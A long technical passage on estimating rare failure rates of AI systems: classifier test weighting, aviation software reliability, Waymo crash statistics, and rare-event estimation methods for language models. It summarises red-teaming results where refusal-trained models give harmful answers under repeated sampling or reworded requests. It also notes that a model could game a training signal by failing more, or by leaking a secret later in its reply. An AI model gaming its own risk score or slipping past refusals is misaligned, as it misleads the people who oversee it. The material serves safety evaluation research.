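The test set has one completion per prompt, but the deployed generator keeps sampling until the classifier accepts a completion. Suppose that 90% of prompts are calm scenes, where the classifier accepts every completion and none is injurious. The other 10% are fight scenes, where it accepts one completion in ten, and one in 1,000 of those it accepts contains an injury. Fight scenes then make up only about 1% of the accepted test snippets, and the simple ratio of injurious accepted snippets to all accepted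 snippets is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In deployment, nearly every fight scene eventually gets an accepted completion, so fight scenes supply about 10% of the output and the true rate is about 10⁻⁴, about nine times the simple ratio.

Acceptance varied widely between prompts. When the generator retried after each rejection, the classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of its completions, at least twice the share for random snippets, because difficult prompts took many attempts.

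To correct for this, the researchers generated 100 new completions for each prompt x and measured the share A(x) that the classifier accepted. They gave the prompt a weight of w(x) = 1/A(x) and estimated

failure rate = Σ w(x) · c(x, y) / Σ w(x),

where the sums run over the accepted test snippets, y is the completion, and c(x, y) is 1 if the labellers marked it as injurious and 0 otherwise. In the example, a fight scene gets a weight of 10, which restores its proper share of the output.

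For the last classifier, the estimate was 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a 95% interval from 0 to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The interval came from a *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the test prompts, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. A bootstrap can only reuse the misses already found, and about 13% of the new samples leave out both of them. The lower limit is therefore zero, even though the filter does sometimes fail. If the test had found no misses, both limits would have been zero.

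Ziegler and colleagues thought the interval was probably too narrow, for the related reason that the test could easily overlook misses with large weights. Each weight offsets the prompt's chance of acceptance, so the weights of all the accepted snippets add up to roughly 100,000, the number of test prompts. An estimate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ therefore means that the two misses had a combined weight of only about 2.2. Both came from prompts where the classifier accepted nearly everything. A single miss with the maximum weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about one in a thousand. Such a miss would come from a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate, which usually contributes no accepted snippet to the test.

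As a rough check, an exact interval for two failures in 73,700 equally weighted snippets runs from 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. Its upper limit is nearly twice the bootstrap's, and it still does not account for an unseen failure with a large weight. The project's target of 99.999% reliability, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, lies inside this interval, so the test could not establish whether the filter had met it. By the rule of three, showing that the filter had met the target would have required about 300,000 accepted completions with no injuries.

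### Telling two filters apart

Comparing two systems takes more data than putting a bound on one. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of trials for each system is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the completions the baseline filter accepts contain an injury, and adversarial training halves that rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Detecting the difference would take about 1.6 million accepted completions per classifier, more than 20 times what the project had. Those samples would contain about 47 failures for the baseline and 24 for the improved filter. Detecting a halving takes about that many failures whatever the baseline rate, so at a baseline rate of one in a million it would take 47 million completions per classifier.

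Testing both filters on the same completions can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the weaker filter misses everything the better one misses, so only its extra misses matter, and about half a million shared completions would be enough. In the actual test, the baseline and the last classifier shared only one of their two misses.

### When the labels are less reliable than the system

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. The labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the test set, which is about 180 times the estimated failure rate. The auditor settled those cases but could not catch errors that both labellers made. If each labeller were independently wrong about 0.2% of the time, both would be wrong on about four snippets in a million, roughly a sixth of the estimated failure rate. The actual rate of shared errors is probably higher, because labellers tend to make mistakes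 on the same snippets.

There is a standard correction for an imperfect judge. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the judge marks as harmful, and a the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. If the true rate is p, the measured rate m is

m = s·p + a·(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (m − a)/(s − a).

This correction works well when harm is common. With s = 95%, a = 0.1% and a measured rate of 2.4%, the corrected rate is 2.42%.

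Correcting for the judge's false alarms becomes unreliable when the true failure rate, p, is much smaller than the false-alarm rate, a. If p is 10⁻⁵ and a is 0.001, the measured rate is about 0.00101, nearly all of it false alarms. Overestimating a by 1% then gives a corrected rate slightly below zero, and underestimating it by 1% gives double the true rate. Measuring a to within 1% would take about 40 million outputs already known to be harmless, and confirming that they are harmless would require a better judge.

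A more practical approach is to recheck every accepted output that the judge marks as harmful. A million outputs would include about 1,000 of these, few enough for experts to read closely. If the recheck removes all the false alarms, a becomes zero and the correction is p = m/s. If the judge overlooks half the failures, the estimate will then be half what it should be, a serious error but much smaller than before.

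The developer can estimate s, the share of failures that the judge spots, by hiding known failures among the test outputs. The hidden failures have to be as subtle as the ones that get past the classifier. A judge who spots 99% of ordinary injuries may spot far fewer of those that the classifier accepts, since wording that misleads a classifier can also mislead a person.

Rechecking also exposes disagreements about the definition. The researchers considered both of the last classifier's misses doubtful. One was the remark about someone who hadn't looked so good. The other was a line implying that someone had died in the past, which met the written rule but was far from a direct description of harm. If both count, the estimated failure rate is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. If neither counts, the classifier had no failures in about 73,700 accepted snippets, so the estimate is zero and the rule of three gives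 an upper bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵.

### Lessons from safety-critical software

Aircraft software engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, a single copy fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would need about 114 years to expect one failure.

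Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A text filter is closer to this exception than to a flight controller, because its developer can run it on many prompts at once. But they also pointed out that testers have to determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Labelling three billion story completions twice each, at ten seconds a label, would take over 8,000 years of full-time work.

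Extrapolating from earlier fixes does not avoid the need for long tests. In this method, developers fix each failure as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls, and predict the rate after further fixes. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. The same objection applies to extrapolating from rounds of adversarial training to a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs.

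*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. Developers first find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier test results may not apply to the repaired system. This problem seems at least as serious for neural networks, because retraining can change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the failure it was meant to fix.

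Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem from the Bayesian side, asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t),

so the odds of surviving another t₀ hours are only even. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million has to be nearly convinced before the test begins.

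A developer's good record with earlier systems does not justify such a strong belief. If n earlier products from the same process all met the target, and the observer started with no opinion about the process, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of missing the target. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each new AI model is much more capable than the last.

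Very low targets can still be meaningful. Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour implies about a 10% chance of any failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is a reasonable requirement for a safety-critical system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

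### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars are a well-documented example of a deployed AI system with rare catastrophic failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far they would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

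If some deaths do occur, the distances grow quickly:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

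Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that this and similar studies relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters for large improvements. For an 80% reduction in deaths, the normal approximation gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million required even if nobody dies. The objection matters little for a 20% improvement, where the test would involve dozens of deaths, and it does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula.

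Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND argument. Strigini also states the argument's main assumption, that neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the test.

### What the driverless record can resolve in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages, and the exact intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known.

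| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Even three serious crashes are enough for a clear result, because human drivers would have had many more. The data are much weaker for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. At that rate, they would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

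Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths over the distance it has driven. Even if Waymo had no deaths, its mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles they require, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, so the right rate for city streets could be quite different. Waymo said in an earlier update that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would need about 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles required to confirm a 20% reduction in deaths, though a larger reduction would take less time to confirm.

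An outside analysis supports the findings for less severe crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06 (Smart Cities Dive). Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers (Carrier Management, 2026). In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

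Label error affects these comparisons too. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, so someone had to judge which of Waymo's minor collisions qualified. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Label errors this common would make it impossible to measure a failure rate of one in a million, but they matter much less when the two groups' rates differ by a factor of four or more.

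Waymo's results apply only to surface streets, because its comparison excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also cited the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation. The June 2026 recall over closed construction zones concerned high-speed roads, which are largely outside the comparison. Waymo also combines miles from many software releases, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The results are therefore an average across releases, and a new release could be more dangerous than that average for millions of miles before the crash statistics showed it.

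## Estimating failure rates too small for random sampling

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion random trials without a failure. *Low-probability estimation* tries to estimate rates this small with far fewer trials. Some methods make failures more common and then correct for the change, while others extrapolate from cases where the model nearly failed. These methods can cut the number of trials by orders of magnitude, but they depend on assumptions that random sampling does not need. When an assumption is wrong, the estimate is often too low.

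### Random inputs and repeated outputs

Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of computed probabilities, so the same request can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Let f(x) be the probability that input x gets a harmful output, and D(x) the probability of that input in deployment. The overall failure rate is

Σ D(x) · f(x).

A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one input in a million always causes a failure, or that every input has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. Developers can search for dangerous inputs only in the first case. In the second, all inputs are equally risky, and anyone who repeats a request often enough will eventually get a harmful answer.

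Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking one answer per request can miss many of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, the answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

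An automated judge labelled these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the 74% may still be errors.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal distribution, under which failures are more common, and gives each harmful output y an importance weight of p(y)/q(y). Here p(y) is the probability that the model produces y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. As in weighted training, q cancels, so the average weight estimates the model's failure rate, with harmless samples counting as zero. Suppose a request can lead to two kinds of harmful answer, A and B:

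| Answer | Probability from the model | Probability from the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind A | 0.000008 | 0.4 | 0.00002 |
| Harmful, kind B | 0.000002 | 0.1 | 0.00002 |
| Harmless | 0.99999 | 0.5 | counts as zero |

A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal contains about 500 harmful ones, so the estimate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000 = 10⁻⁵, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Random sampling would need 100 million answers for the same precision, and 1,000 random answers would have a 1% chance of containing any failure.

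The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated runs equals the true rate, provided the proposal can produce every harmful output the model can. A single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose the proposal produces A half the time but B only once in a million samples. B now has a weight of 2. In 99.9% of runs, B does not appear, so the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ and counts only A. In the remaining runs, one instance of B raises the estimate to about 0.002, or 200 times the true rate.

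A typical run would not reveal the problem, because all the harmful samples have the same weight and the calculated standard error is still about 3%. If B is the catastrophic kind and A the borderline kind, the estimate leaves out the failures that matter most. Drawing a tenth of the samples from the original model would cap every weight at ten, but B would still be missing from nearly every run.

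The judge's false alarms distort the estimate as much as they do in random sampling. In the first example, a harmless answer has a weight of about 2, so one false alarm among the 1,000 samples would add 0.002 to an estimate that should be 0.00001. Developers can at least recheck the flagged answers with unusually large weights first.

Long outputs are also difficult because the weight of a whole output is the product of one ratio per token. If a proposal makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole output becomes about 17,000 times as likely. Small differences between the proposal and the model can therefore produce very unequal weights.

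### Searching for dangerous inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling over inputs on three small models with one, two and four layers. They gave the models eight kinds of random token strings, such as English words or fragments of Python code. In place of a catastrophe, they estimated how often a model would rank an arbitrary target token as the most likely next token. The models always output their top-ranked token, so the input alone determined whether the event occurred.

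They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true rates. They selected 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Random sampling with that many runs would miss most of these events.

One of Wu and Hilton's proposals adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to make the target more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can take account of combinations of tokens. The first, simpler method worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Both did better than the extrapolation methods that Wu and Hilton tried.

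The test was artificial because every input token was independent of the others, unlike in real text, and because a developer worried about a single output token could block it. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that more advanced sampling methods might have performed better.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if someone can calculate the weights. For most human attacks, nobody can. Redwood's contractors found many failures of the injury filter, but their attacks can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because nobody knows how likely a contractor was to write a particular snippet or how likely that snippet was to occur in ordinary fan fiction.

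### Sampling from failure-prone versions of a model

For a fixed request, the proposal can be an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. RePULSe uses such a proposal for training, but here it serves only to measure the original model. Angell and colleagues matched the results of random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a rate of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 random answers would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure.

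They could check their estimates only against 10,000 random answers per request, so the comparison provides little evidence about rates below 10⁻⁴. They left out requests for which random sampling found no failures. The method also produced much lower estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², but these have not been checked independently.

A model's failure rate on one request may be a poor guide to its rate on similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original would have underestimated the risk from that topic by a factor of about two million.

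Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a trained proposal on much rarer events. Earlier methods built a proposal from examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the failure almost never happens. Yang and colleagues instead trained the proposal on a graded signal of progress towards the event. During training, they monitored the effective sample size and held the proposal closer to the original model when the weights became too unequal. This helps with unequal weights, but it cannot detect a kind of failure that never appears in the samples, as the example of A and B shows.

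They tested more than 300 events with known rates as low as 10⁻⁹, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ that depended on whether particular tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the compute used to train the proposal. The advantage is larger than in the study by Angell and colleagues partly because rarer events require proportionally more random samples.

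The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for events with rates below 10⁻⁷ were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. These events were also easier to define than real harm. Yang and colleagues used small models because checking hundreds of such estimates takes a lot of sampling.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

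Another approach, *splitting*, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It dates from 1951, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close input x comes to causing a failure, with a score of 0 or more counting as a failure. The procedure is:

1. Draw a set of random inputs, for example 1,000, and score them.
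2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach, and discard the inputs below it.
3. Copy the remaining inputs until there are 1,000 again, then change each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs until the level reaches 0.

If the levels are L₁, L₂, and so on up to 0, the failure rate is the product

P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃, given s ≥ L₂) × …

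If a tenth of the inputs pass each level, nine levels reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 independent inputs at each level, the standard error would be about 28% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 12 billion inputs for the same precision. The reduction is smaller in practice, because the random steps also require running the model and the copies do not become fully independent.

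If no failure exists, the level keeps rising towards 0 without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the procedure once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report a rate of zero. This is reasonable because further levels can only lower the estimate, but it does not prove that the model never fails.

Splitting depends on the score rising gradually as an input approaches failure. If a model misbehaves only when the input contains an exact password, and all other inputs get similar scores, splitting cannot favor inputs that are close to the password and will probably estimate a failure rate of zero. Splitting can also miss a failure that begins from ordinary-looking inputs, because it may discard those inputs at an early level in favor of others with higher scores.

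Webb and colleagues worked with inputs such as images, which are easier to change in small steps than text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by splitting a model's answers while it writes them. At several points they sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely failure seems, then give each group about the same number of continuations.

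Suppose two of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous, and each answer starts with a weight of 0.01. The method turns the two dangerous-looking answers into 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It reduces the other 98 to 50, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the dangerous-looking copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

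All the text comes from the original model, so the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, though poor groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text at a rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The best version, which grouped answers first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score, was about twice as efficient as random sampling. Efficiency fell to 0.38 times that of random sampling with the toxicity score alone, and to 0.18 times with random groups.

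Even for the best version, the standard deviation of the estimates between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the failure rate itself. The average of 40 runs was within 5% of the reference rate, but this close match is partly luck, because the reference came from only about 13 failures in a million random answers and has a standard error of about 28%.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, which made failures six to seven times as common, and recalculated the rate from their existing samples. Two methods with proposals built for the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low. Samples from such specialised proposals may contain almost none of the outputs that a broader definition adds. Three weighted ensemble versions that used internal activations gave estimates within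 about 2% of the reference.

### Estimates from a model's activations

The methods described so far all have to produce a failure or come close to one. Wu and Hilton describe a hypothetical model for which this is impossible. It outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular code, but treating the codes as random gives an easy estimate of the probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

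Their main extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses the activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It separates each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 sampled inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would make the model choose the target token.

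Suppose the target token ranks first only when both parts are large, and each part is large once in 10,000 inputs. The sample would contain about 6.5 large values of each part, but probably no input with both. Pairing every sampled value of one part with every sampled value of the other gives about 43 successes out of 4.3 billion pairs, or 10⁻⁸, which is correct if the parts are independent. But parts that are uncorrelated on average can still be related at their extremes, and then the estimate is too high or too low.

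In Wu and Hilton's comparison, QLD did worse than importance sampling but better than a simple method that fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The Alignment Research Center is still interested in extrapolation because it may work even when no search can find a failing input, and because developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate.

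Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to activations instead. They fitted a probability distribution to the activations from random inputs, and measured closeness to failure as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Activations can change in small steps, so the procedure works much as it does for images. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the searches over inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events, and QLD's estimates were too high. The new method's estimates centred more closely on the true rates but were more scattered.

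The method's accuracy depends on the fitted distribution. Some of its estimates were far too low, especially for inputs made of random hexadecimal characters, and Parulekar and Liu traced these underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The method may also produce activations that match no real input. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe the result as diagnostic evidence, not a certified limit on the risk.

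### Scoring an estimate

The ordinary squared error is useless for comparing these methods. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², although it would tell a developer that the failure never happens. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends on the ratio of the true rate r to the estimate g:

r/g − ln(r/g) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. At a factor of 100, the losses are 94.4 and 3.6. The loss is therefore larger for underestimates, which suits catastrophic failures, but an estimate of zero makes it infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, using the true rates of the other target tokens. A developer without any known true rates could not make that correction.

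Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite:

r^(α−2) × ∫ (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from r to g.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes overestimates relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too high about as much as one ten times too low. At α = 2, it is nearly the same as the Itakura–Saito divergence. ε also determines how heavily the loss penalizes an estimate of zero, but varying it over four orders of magnitude did not change the rankings.

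Which method did best depended on α. At α = 1.5, activation splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than activation splitting because its tendency to overestimate protected it from the larger penalty for underestimates. For a catastrophe, a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice, as long as it can still distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

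Errors in the reference rates also affect these comparisons. At a true rate of 10⁻⁹, the event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion random inputs, so the measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that this error was small compared with the methods' own errors, but it makes close results for the rarest events hard to interpret.

### Forecasting the worst query in deployment

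Jones and colleagues forecast the most dangerous query that a model will meet among many more queries than its developers can test. They start with the probability f(x) that each test query produces the behaviour in question, which can be informative even when no test query has yet produced it. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln f(x)),

and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score will be close to a straight line at the top of the range. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

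ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest probability of failure is 10⁻⁶ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁹. A line through these two points makes the exponent shrink by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The highest probability is then forecast to be 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 queries and about 0.002 among 100,000. The forecast is sensitive to chance. If the highest probability in the test had been 10⁻⁷, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been nearly 40 times lower.

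Jones and colleagues used language models to write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, this share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were apparently off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

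The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, so concentrating on the highest scores clearly helped. The difference was larger in forecasts of how often a query would exceed a chosen probability of failure. There, the line through the highest scores was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the bell curve by three to four.

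Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which can be calculated in a single run of the model, but a harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. All the tests used the same kind of query for evaluation and deployment.

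### Why the forecasts can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum worked out where these forecasts go wrong. For large enough test sets, and apart from a remainder that is small for many kinds of tail, the forecast minus the true worst score equals

rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The *rank term* comes from chance in which queries are in the test set. Apart from its scale, it has the same distribution for every model, and with ten points it makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The *curvature term* appears when the true relationship bends away from the line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The *occupancy term* appears when deployment includes a rare kind of dangerous query that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

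In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the attacks, whatever fitting method is used. Importance sampling fails for much the same reason when its proposal distribution misses a kind of failure.

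Schwarzer and Niekum found the same tendency with real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. This result may differ from the 34% that Jones and colleagues found because they generated the queries for each substance from a single instruction, and such queries probably vary less than real users' prompts.

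### Training for forecastable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly divide a set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

A model could make the forecast accurate by becoming more dangerous, for example by failing on the test prompts as often as on the deployment prompts. In one run with no protection against this and a fixed division of the prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any part of an update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

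They tested this version on a small language model that had to keep a password secret. On new passwords, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, so a typical error became about eight times smaller. Training the model directly to keep the secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

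The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training on the task. A further correction based on the training data raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

A gentler version is designed to change the model as little as possible. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. This matters because the main version had gone wrong on these prompts in early runs, when the model stopped giving normal replies.

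A model might also lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password experiment, the score measured only whether the reply began with the password, so the model could have learned to reveal it later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. The method also needs deployment-sized sets of prompts for training, so it is most useful to a developer who will later make many forecasts from small test sets.

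### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by the access they need, the range in which researchers have tested them, and whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate failure rates.

| Method | Access needed | Range tested | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Gradients, and the exact probability of each input | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Too low, often zero |
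| Importance sampling over outputs (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Down to about 10⁻⁴ | Too low if the proposal misses a kind of failure |
| Importance sampling with a trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Too low if the proposal misses a kind of failure |
| Weighted ensemble sampling (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue unfinished answers, and preferably activations | About 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻² | Right on average, but single runs vary widely |
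| Activation splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Little overall bias, but some estimates far too low |
| Activation extrapolation, QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Activations | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Too high, especially for the rarest events |
| Extreme-value line (Jones and colleagues) | Probability of failure for each test query | Up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test | Mixed, but too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of query |

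Outside evaluators often lack access to a model's weights or activations. They can still use weighted ensemble sampling with only a harm score, if the developer lets them continue unfinished answers. This harm-score version did worse than random sampling on the story task, but was competitive with proposal-based methods on Llama 3.1 8B. To fit the extreme-value line, evaluators can estimate each query's probability of failure from repeated answers, though this takes more computation.

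Schwarzer and Niekum point out that importance sampling and splitting work by causing many failures, which could be dangerous if the model can act in the world. An evaluator who tests an agent this way has to contain its actions. Extrapolation is less risky because it can use test cases in which nothing goes wrong.

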